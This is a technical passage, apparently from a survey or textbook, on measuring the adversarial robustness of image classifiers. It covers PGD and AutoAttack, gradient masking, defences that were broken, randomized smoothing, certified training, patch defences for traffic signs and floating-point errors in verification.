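Researchers usually summarise such searches as adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a given attack finds no misclassified point in the surrounding region. Running another attack on those inputs can lower this share but never raise it. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the share of test inputs that are robust.

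### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established it as a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also credits them with popularising adversarial accuracy as a measure.

Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. PGD keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. For a classifier, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If each pixel may change by up to ε, the attack works like this:

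1. Start at a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any pixel that has left its allowed range back at the nearest limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network gives a wrong answer or the steps run out, then perhaps restart from another random point.

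As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ))),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. Take a pixel with brightness 100 on the 255-step scale and ε of eight steps, so that it may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103, α is two steps and a brighter value keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection lowers to 108.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find inputs with much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist.

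### Why an attack can miss a counterexample

Each PGD step is meant to increase the loss, so PGD can get stuck at a local optimum, a point with a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest in the region. This can happen with PRDNN's repair of the points 0.5 and 1.5, where the repaired network computes −1.6x up to x = 1 and about 0.533x − 1 after that. If the output must not exceed −0.5 between 0.5 and 1.5, every input above 1 in that range is a violation. Below 1, the output increases as x decreases, so a PGD run that starts there moves to x = 0.5, where the output is an acceptable −0.8, and stops. A restart above 1 finds a violation immediately.

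Restarts help less with the toy network from the first section, whose output exceeds 0.5 only between x = 0.505 and x = 0.515. Outside the interval from 0.50 to 0.52 the network is flat. The gradient is therefore zero at 98% of starting points, and PGD never moves from them. Even from x = 0.501, which is on the slope, the result depends on the settings:

- With steps of 0.05, the first step lands at 0.551, on the flat part beyond the peak.
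- With steps of 0.0001, PGD needs 41 steps to reach a violation, so an attack limited to 40 steps reports none.
- With steps of 0.002, it finds a violation on the third step.

Researchers call gradients masked if they give an attack no useful direction even though counterexamples exist. Very high confidence alone can mask a network's gradients. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying its last layer by 100 changes these to 300, 100 and 0, which leaves every decision the same. But the probability of the second class drops from about 11% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes exactly zero, so PGD stops.

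Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. An attack on the cross-entropy only reduced its accuracy from 81.3% to 79.7%, but other attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that doesn't depend on the tester's choice of settings. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

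- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress after 22 of its 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn. The basic form of this loss is −(z_y − z_r)/(z₁ − z₃), where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_r the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. It equals −2/3 both for the scores 3, 1 and 0 and for 300, 100 and 0, so rescaling can't hide the gradient.
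- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.
- Square Attack uses random search and up to 5,000 queries. It needs the network's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if it survives all four.

### Defences that passed their own tests

Many researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples, tested them with attacks and reported high adversarial accuracy, only for others to break them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as a cycle that has lasted more than a decade. In an early case from 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

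Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of the seven included an operation without a usable gradient, such as a filter that removes noise from the image. The attack ran the filter normally but computed the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. Others made random changes to the image or the network, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. These and similar techniques reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other.

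Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masked gradients. For example, random sampling may find failures that a gradient attack misses, or an attack may not succeed more often when the region is made much larger. Some researchers then began to treat a defence without these signs as safe. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs don't cover every case, so their absence is only weak evidence that a defence is safe.

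Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 networks from recent publications. Adversarial accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Three of the CIFAR-10 results show why one attack isn't enough. They come from a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, one by Pang and others, and one with a defence called k-winners-take-all. All numbers are accuracies in percent.

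| | Mądry and colleagues | Pang and others | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1 | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| Published result under attack | 47.0 | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Auto-PGD, other loss | 44.3 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four together | 44.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 |

The second network would have seemed extremely robust if tested only with Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy. On the third, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the attack without gradients was the most effective. The first network lost only three points, which fits the conjecture Mądry and colleagues made about PGD. Training on adversarial examples is one of the few defences that later attacks haven't broken.

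The 18.5% accuracy estimate was still too high for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values survive, so the output jumps and the gradient is valid only very close to the input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a version with a claimed adversarial accuracy of 50.0%, which its developers had tested using attacks with only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Running PGD for 400 steps didn't help much, because it seemed to find failures only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly shifted copies of the image at each step. After 100 of these steps, accuracy was 0.16%.

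That attack is adaptive, meaning that it was designed for a particular defence. Hardly any researchers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen recent defences they studied, most of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Often, the developers had reused an attack that had worked on an older defence without changing it to suit the new one.

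One of the thirteen was a detector that flagged images whose classification was unusually sensitive to random noise. Its developers claimed it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally high score, which the detector can pick up. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered images so that the network's scores matched those of a normal image from another class, with or without random noise. The detector caught none of these images.

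If the only evidence for a defence is a test by its own developers, the published adversarial accuracy is probably too high, and for an unusual defence it may be far too high.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has become the usual minimum test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Good practice also includes an adaptive attack, several different kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has run long enough. These three recommendations come from a 2019 checklist cited in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

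Researchers often shorten the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and attacks only a quarter of the test images, among other shortcuts. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench, a small difference compared with past errors. Differences in software can matter too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and offer a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions.

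Adaptive attacks still take expert work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) by giving language-model agents the description and code of 75 defences. One agent broke 75% of the simplified teaching examples but only 13% of the defences with original research code. The best result on the research code was 21%. Those figures are from March 2025, and today's rates are probably a lot higher because language models have improved so much.

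Adversarial accuracy is also an average, so it can hide the most vulnerable inputs. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave 1% of the training images wrong labels and then trained a network with the method of Mądry and colleagues. They took the mislabelled images whose wrong labels the network had learned and used PGD to search for a small change that would restore the original label. The search succeeded for 91.1% of these images, while an ordinary attack succeeded for 36.8% of correctly classified images. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because a mislabelled image that resembles its true class should be easy to push back, but it does show that a network with a respectable average can still be very vulnerable on some inputs.

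### The arithmetic of random samples

Random sampling is weaker than a good attack, but it can bound the share of a region on which the network fails, at a stated confidence level. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently and uniformly from the region and the network passes on all of them. If the failing share were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 3/n, that probability is about 5%, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failing share is below about 3/n.

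Marzari, Bicego and colleagues use the general version in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2026). To show with error probability δ that at least a share R of the region passes, a tester needs n ≥ ln δ / ln R successful draws and no failures. Showing that at least 99% passes takes 299 draws at 95% confidence, and showing that at least 99.9% passes takes 6,905 draws at 99.9% confidence. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. Marzari and colleagues train decision trees to propose boxes in which a property seems to hold, then keep a box only if enough samples from it pass.

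The result limits how large the failing part can be, but a failing part may still exist. In a five-dimensional region, as for ACAS Xu, a failing cube one hundredth as wide as the region on each side fills (1/100)⁵ of the region, or one part in ten billion. With 1.5 million uniform draws, the number of simulated encounters in the collision-avoidance system's certification work, the chance of hitting the cube is 0.015%. A 95% chance requires about 30 billion draws, which is feasible but takes more than eight hours at a million draws per second. For the 784 pixels of a digit, however, even a failing cube half as wide as the region on each side fills only one part in 10²³⁶.

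An attacker may find the small cube easily. Suppose the five inputs range from 0 to 1 and the network outputs the smallest of them, which must not exceed 0.99. The failing cube is the corner where all five inputs are above 0.99. Following the gradient raises the smallest input, so PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches the corner in at most 50 steps from any starting point. If the network instead outputs ReLU(smallest input − 0.99), which must be 0, the counterexamples are the same, but the gradient is zero everywhere outside the cube, so PGD does no better than random sampling.

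### Randomized smoothing

Random samples can support a guarantee for every point of a region if the engineer replaces the classifier with a smoothed version of it, a method called randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the method's exact guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Start with any network f. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that f is most likely to give for the noisy image. Let p be a lower limit on the probability of that class. If p is more than one half, g returns the same class for every input within the Euclidean distance

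R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst-case network consistent with p. Moving the input by a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy images by d. The class loses the most probability when its boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to this shift, leaving it with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The proof does not depend on how f works, so it applies to networks of any size.

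Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. It guesses the class from a small batch of noisy images, counts how often f returns that class in a larger batch, and turns the count into a lower confidence limit for p. If the limit isn't above one half, the program abstains. With an error rate of α = 0.001, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. For a limit of 0.9, f must return the guessed class on about 9,090 of 10,000 images.

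If all 10,000 samples agree, the limit is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, and R is about 0.80 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 agreeing samples, R rises only to about 0.95. The error rate α applies to each certificate separately, so a set of 10,000 certificates could contain about ten false ones.

In a CIFAR-10 photograph, a distance of 0.80 allows all 3,072 values to change at once by about 3.7 steps on the 255-step scale. The ball of that radius therefore contains the box with ε = 3/255 but not the one with ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. That radius allows all 150,528 values to change at once by about a third of a step. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12% and the classifier's ordinary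 accuracy was 44%.

The computation is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, still give 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input as typical.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. Suppose the toy network f returns "high" if its output exceeds 0.5 and "low" otherwise. At x = 0.51 it returns "high", but with σ = 0.25, only about 1.6% of noisy copies of x fall into the narrow interval where f does so. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "low" at this point, with a certified radius of about 0.54. The certificate is correct for g, but f still violates its property there.

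A proof about the network f doesn't carry over to the smoothed classifier g either. With σ = 0.25, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by a distance of about 14, so almost all the noisy copies lie outside any small region on which an engineer has repaired f. Relying on a smoothing certificate requires deploying g, which means running f many times for each prediction. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs per ImageNet prediction, which took 0.15 seconds.

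Smoothing can also provide evidence that an attack can't. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines several networks and deliberately obscures their gradients with noise. A failed gradient attack on such a system is weak evidence of robustness, for the reasons Athalye and colleagues gave in 2018. Sadig and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a smoothing certificate for the combined classifier.

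### Where tests reach further than region proofs

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, no matter how hard the property is to prove. AutoAttack takes at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, so it can run on networks for which a verifier's bounds are useless. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies PGD to large general-purpose models that accept images.

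Random sampling and Square Attack need only the outputs, so a tester can run them on the deployed program, including its image compression, preprocessing and rounding. A region proof usually concerns a mathematical description of the network alone.

A successful attack also produces a specific input on which the network fails. An engineer can look for the cause and add the input to a repair set. To repair a region around the input instead of just the input, the engineer still has to choose the region's size.

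After the repair, attacks can search the area just outside the proven region, which most experiments on repaired networks neglect. If the proof covers changes of up to 2/255, the tester can run PGD with a limit of 4/255. Any failure PGD finds must lie outside the proven region if the proof is correct.

Gradient attacks may do poorly near boundaries after some repairs. PRDNN's output can jump at the boundary between two linear pieces, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. REASSURE switches its patch off within a narrow band, which a PGD step can easily skip. For networks repaired with these tools, the tester should add Square Attack or random sampling near the boundary.

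## The same networks measured by proof and by attack

Running an attack and a verifier on the same test set gives an upper and a lower limit on the share of robust inputs, because the attack can find inputs that are not robust and the verifier can prove that others are.

### Proved, broken and undecided

Call a test image robust if the network gives the correct label at every point of the region around it. The share of robust images is the true robust accuracy, which nobody can usually compute directly. Every image that a sound verifier proves is robust, and every robust image survives every attack. Counting the images gives

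certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy is a weaker upper limit, because each region includes the unchanged image. Here is an invented test set of 100 images:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 10 |
| Broken by the attack | 25 |
| Proved by the verifier | 50 |
| Undecided | 15 |

Certified accuracy is 50%, and adversarial accuracy is 65% because it also counts the 15 undecided images, which survived the attack. Suppose 9 of these images are robust but the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it, and the other 6 have counterexamples that the attack missed. True robust accuracy is then 59%. A better verifier could raise certified accuracy and a better attack could lower adversarial accuracy, but neither could pass 59%. The table would look the same if all 15 images were robust, or none, so we can't tell from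 the size of the gap whether the attack was weak or the proofs were loose.

Overlapping ranges don't show which of two networks is more robust. If a second network had 55% certified and 60% adversarial accuracy on the same images, either network could be more robust. A network with 66% certified accuracy would have to be more robust than the first.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very small. The RobustBench ranking includes a small CIFAR-10 classifier trained to be verifiable. With changes of up to 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so about 40 of the usual 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. Its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%.

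### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to certify

Networks trained on adversarial examples usually have a very wide gap between their accuracy under attack and the accuracy a verifier can prove. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested two such networks on CIFAR-10. One kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, but a verifier given up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The other kept 41.62% at 8/255, and the verifier certified none of the images. Most of this gap probably comes from loose proofs, since stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks only slightly.

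A small example shows how the proofs become loose. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the score of its only rival. Let h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x) on the region where x is between 1 and 2. Network A computes the margin as 10h₁ − 9h₂, and network B computes it as h₁. Both margins equal x, so both networks are correct throughout the region, with a lowest margin of 1.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact lower limit of 1 for B. For A it gives 10·1 − 9·2 = −8, because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The cross-entropy loss for a margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An attack finds the same worst input, x = 1, in both networks, with a loss of 0.31. Adversarial training therefore does not favor B over A. The loss computed from the interval bounds is 0.31 for B but 8.00 for A.

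Linear relaxation would account for the cancellation of the terms in A. But in deep networks with many unstable units, it also produces loose bounds, and splitting on those units can take too long.

Trained networks have far larger interval losses than network A. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) measured losses of roughly 100,000 to a million for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, whereas guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Training against multi-step attacks produced tighter bounds than training against single-step attacks, but those bounds were still much too loose for a proof.

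### Certified training

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the bounds in the training loss. For each training image,

loss at the attacked image ≤ worst loss in the region ≤ loss computed from the bounds.

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side but can leave the worst loss high. Training on interval bounds alone lowers the right-hand side, which forces the worst loss down too. However, it also penalises networks like A that are robust but have loose bounds. This restricts the functions the network can learn, and ordinary accuracy falls.

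Most current methods mix the two losses. The simplest version is

(1 − α)·(attack loss) + α·(bound loss),

where α is between 0 and 1. A small α can be enough because the bound loss starts so high. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, they tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Ordinary and adversarial accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy rose at first too, then dropped sharply.

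The mixed loss can be lower than the worst loss in the region, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust there. The guarantee comes from a verifier that runs after training. Loose interval bounds work better in training than tighter ones. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to tighter bounds, which make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. Developers therefore usually train with interval bounds and verify with tighter ones.

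AD-CERT, introduced by Melis and colleagues, also uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network, called the student, learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. If the teacher gives two classes 80% and 10%, the ideal difference between the student's scores for them is ln 8, or about 2.1. In ordinary adversarial training, a larger difference always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss smoother.

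Training on attacked images is essential to the student's robustness. At the 8/255 setting, a student that copied a teacher's probabilities only on clean images, without the bound loss, reached 81.32% ordinary accuracy, higher than the teacher's. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.52%, compared with 42.48% for the teacher.

### Current figures

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but the student learns to match the teacher's values just before the last layer instead of its probabilities. It builds on CC-IBP, which mixes attacked margins with interval bounds and has no teacher. SortNet isn't a ReLU network, and its architecture limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. The table gives ordinary, AutoAttack and certified accuracy in percent, with a dash where the comparisons give no attack result.

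| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (AD-CERT's teachers) | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 73.55 / 41.99 / ≈0 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 32.30 / 27.61 |
| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 69.03 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 36.06 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 30.00 / 26.45 |
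| Interval bounds only | 67.49 / – / 55.99 | 48.51 / – / 35.28 | 26.77 / – / 19.82 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / – / 56.94 | 54.84 / – / 40.39 | 25.69 / – / 18.18 |

The CC-Dist and CC-IBP rows are De Palma's averages over six training runs, and the others come from Melis and colleagues.

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in all three columns, but its networks aren't necessarily the most robust. At 2/255, its true robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, and CC-Dist's lies between 64.43% and 70.62%, so CC-Dist may well be more robust but harder to verify.

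Some rankings are certain if the verifiers are correct. At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is higher than AD-CERT's adversarial accuracy, so SortNet is more robust on these test images. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is higher than the ordinary accuracy of the network trained on interval bounds alone.

The loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with certifiability is clearest at 8/255, where AD-CERT scores almost 20 points below its teacher. The teachers also resist AutoAttack better in all three columns. They are probably more robust than their students, but this has not been proved.

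On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, AD-CERT's student network has a certified accuracy of 93.98%, while its teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.83%. The student is therefore more robust on the test set, by at least 15 images in 10,000. De Palma and colleagues also found cases in which certified training improves resistance to attacks. At large radii on CIFAR-10, networks trained on interval bounds alone resisted attacks better than networks trained with a strong form of adversarial training.

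The "≈0" entries are based on only ten images per teacher. Melis and colleagues spent up to 1,000 seconds trying to verify each image and proved none. De Palma's results on 500 images support the CIFAR-10 entries. But on TinyImageNet, De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for a different adversarially trained network. If the true rate were 17.4%, about 15% of random ten-image samples would contain no image that could be certified.

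AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist also depends on who trained CC-Dist. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods in their own setup, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 points higher. Its lead over the CC-Dist network De Palma had trained was only about half a point. Melis and colleagues used a different teacher and acknowledge that more tuning might have helped CC-Dist.

Certification takes a lot of computing. For each correctly classified image, Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack first and then tried four increasingly powerful verification methods. This process took about three days on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, while training the network took about seven hours. De Palma notes that this kind of verification is too slow to run on each input in real time.

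The best attack results come from much larger networks. The top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The next entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its defence lowered this to 73.10%. The top result is about twice the best certified accuracies at this radius, but these figures describe different networks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the share of undecided images.

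### Patches on traffic signs

Proof and attack can also give lower and upper bounds on the robustness of a defended system instead of a single network. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, studied an attacker who can place one square patch anywhere on a traffic-sign image, covering 2.4% of it, and choose any colours for the patch's pixels.

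They used an existing defence called PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image behind square masks. The images measure 32 × 32 pixels, the patch 5 × 5 and each mask 9 × 9. The 36 masks overlap so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. PatchCleanser certifies a clean image if the classifier gives the correct label behind every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in total.

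To see why this is enough, let M be a mask that covers the patch. With M in place, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier gives the correct label, whether or not another mask is added. PatchCleanser then decides as follows:

- If all 36 single-mask predictions agree, it returns their label. This must be correct, because M's prediction is correct.
- If they disagree, it tests each mask whose prediction differs from the majority by adding every other mask in turn. It accepts the minority label only if the prediction never changes. A wrong label always fails when M is added. If the correct label is in the minority, M passes.
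- If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label. This is correct, because otherwise M would have passed.

PatchCleanser certified almost no signs when used with normally trained classifiers. A mask over the centre of a sign can hide the digits of a speed limit, and one wrong prediction among the 666 prevents certification. In the smaller network, each of the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified.

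Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on images hidden behind random pairs of the same masks, favouring the central ones. They left the defence unchanged, so its proof still applies. These are the results on 2,000 test images, in percent:

| Classifier and training | Clean images, with defence | Certified | Patched images, no defence | Patched images, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
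| Small network, normal | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.4 points. For 1,200 of the 2,000 images, no patch of this size can change the defended ResNet-50's prediction.

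The 85.7% is much weaker evidence. Saxena and colleagues optimised each patch against the classifier without its defence, at one random position per image. The patches were digital, although the paper calls them "real". An attacker who knew about the masks could optimise the patch's position and content against the whole defended system. The true worst-case accuracy lies between 60.0% and 85.7%, and these tests do little to narrow that range. The certificate may also be too strict, since a wrong answer under one pair of masks doesn't mean that a patch can exploit it.

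The figures don't prove that the new training improved worst-case accuracy, because the normally trained ResNet-50's range, from 4.8% to 74.6%, overlaps with the range for the newly trained network. An improvement is very likely, but an attack on the defended system would provide much better evidence.

### Audits with planted training examples

The bracket is an average, so it may not reveal a few very vulnerable inputs. Jung and Szyller planted wrongly labelled images to audit the training method of Mądry and colleagues and two variants, MART and TRADES. Accuracy under attack was similar for all three, between 49.8% and 52.7%. But among the planted images whose wrong labels the network had learned, the search for a small change restored the true label for 91% with the original method, 89% with MART and 64% with TRADES.

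This doesn't show that TRADES protects ordinary images better, because the percentages refer to different sets of images. The TRADES network had learned 98% of the wrong labels, compared with 67% for the original method. TRADES may simply have learned the wrong labels more firmly.

Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences. With randomized smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for planted ones, in Euclidean distance. For a network trained with interval and linear bounds, the averages were about 11.7/255 and 2.3/255 per pixel. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius doesn't show such differences, but an engineer can identify the weakly protected images by checking each image's certified radius.

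The search never restored an original label inside a certified radius. A single success would have disproved the certificate for that image or, with smoothing, revealed one of the rare errors the method allows. A successful attack on one image doesn't disprove an adversarial accuracy of 50%, because that figure already includes successful attacks on half the images.

### Invalid comparisons

Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack when both are measured on the same network, inputs and region. One of De Palma's tables appears to violate this, listing 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack for a CC-Dist network on TinyImageNet. The certified figure covers only the first 500 test images, so the discrepancy does not indicate an error in the proof. Those images were easier than the full test set, where certified accuracy averaged 27.61% over six runs.

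Results measured at different radii can sometimes be combined, because a larger region contains every smaller one around the same image. Certified accuracy at a larger radius is a lower limit on robust accuracy at a given radius, and adversarial accuracy at a smaller radius is an upper limit. Neither limit is guaranteed if the larger and smaller radii are swapped. Several RobustBench entries use a radius of 0.031 instead of the standard 8/255 (about 0.0314). A certificate at 0.031 would not quite cover the standard region.

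Mixing norms causes larger errors. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracy for Euclidean distances and accuracy under attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. One of its CIFAR-10 classifiers has 54.8% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Changing every value by 8/255 can produce a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, so 54.8% isn't a lower limit on accuracy under such changes. The smallest reported radius that covers this distance is 2.0, where certified accuracy is 12.5%.

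After Tao and Thakur repaired a CIFAR-10 classifier with PREPARED, it had 71.5% certified accuracy for changes of up to 0.5/255. This figure cannot be compared directly with AD-CERT's 65.08%, which is for changes up to four times as large.

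## Whether the guarantee survives in the running program

A proof about a neural network usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but the deployed program uses numbers of limited precision and rounds after almost every step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, names seven verifiers that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition.

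A guarantee can fail in the running program if the verifier miscalculated its bounds, if the program's outputs differ slightly from those of the network the verifier analysed, or if someone rounded or compressed the weights after the repair.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Many networks run in single precision, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. It can store 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, but not the number between them. Suppose a program computes

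2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

from left to right. In single precision, the first sum rounds back to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. Double precision has 53 significant digits and gives the correct result, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ before adding the 1, so the result depends on the order as well as the precision.

A single rounding changes a number by at most about six parts in a hundred million. But a layer adds hundreds or thousands of products, and when big terms cancel, as they do here, the error can be large compared with the result. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which engineers rarely control. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and software libraries use one that suits the hardware. *TAO* (2025) reports that results also vary because libraries merge several operations into one and schedule parallel work differently.

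A property that holds for a formula can fail in the program that computes it. Mathematically, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example in which the single-precision result falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. For the larger input, the program rounds the denominator up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381, which makes the fraction too small.

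### Errors inside the verifier

A verifier also calculates with rounded numbers. If it rounds a slightly negative lower limit up to zero, it may "prove" a false property. The usual remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact value. Complete verifiers often use a general-purpose solver instead, and most such solvers tolerate small errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, mention that one complete verifier, MIPVerify, sometimes returned "not a number" for networks with some connections removed.

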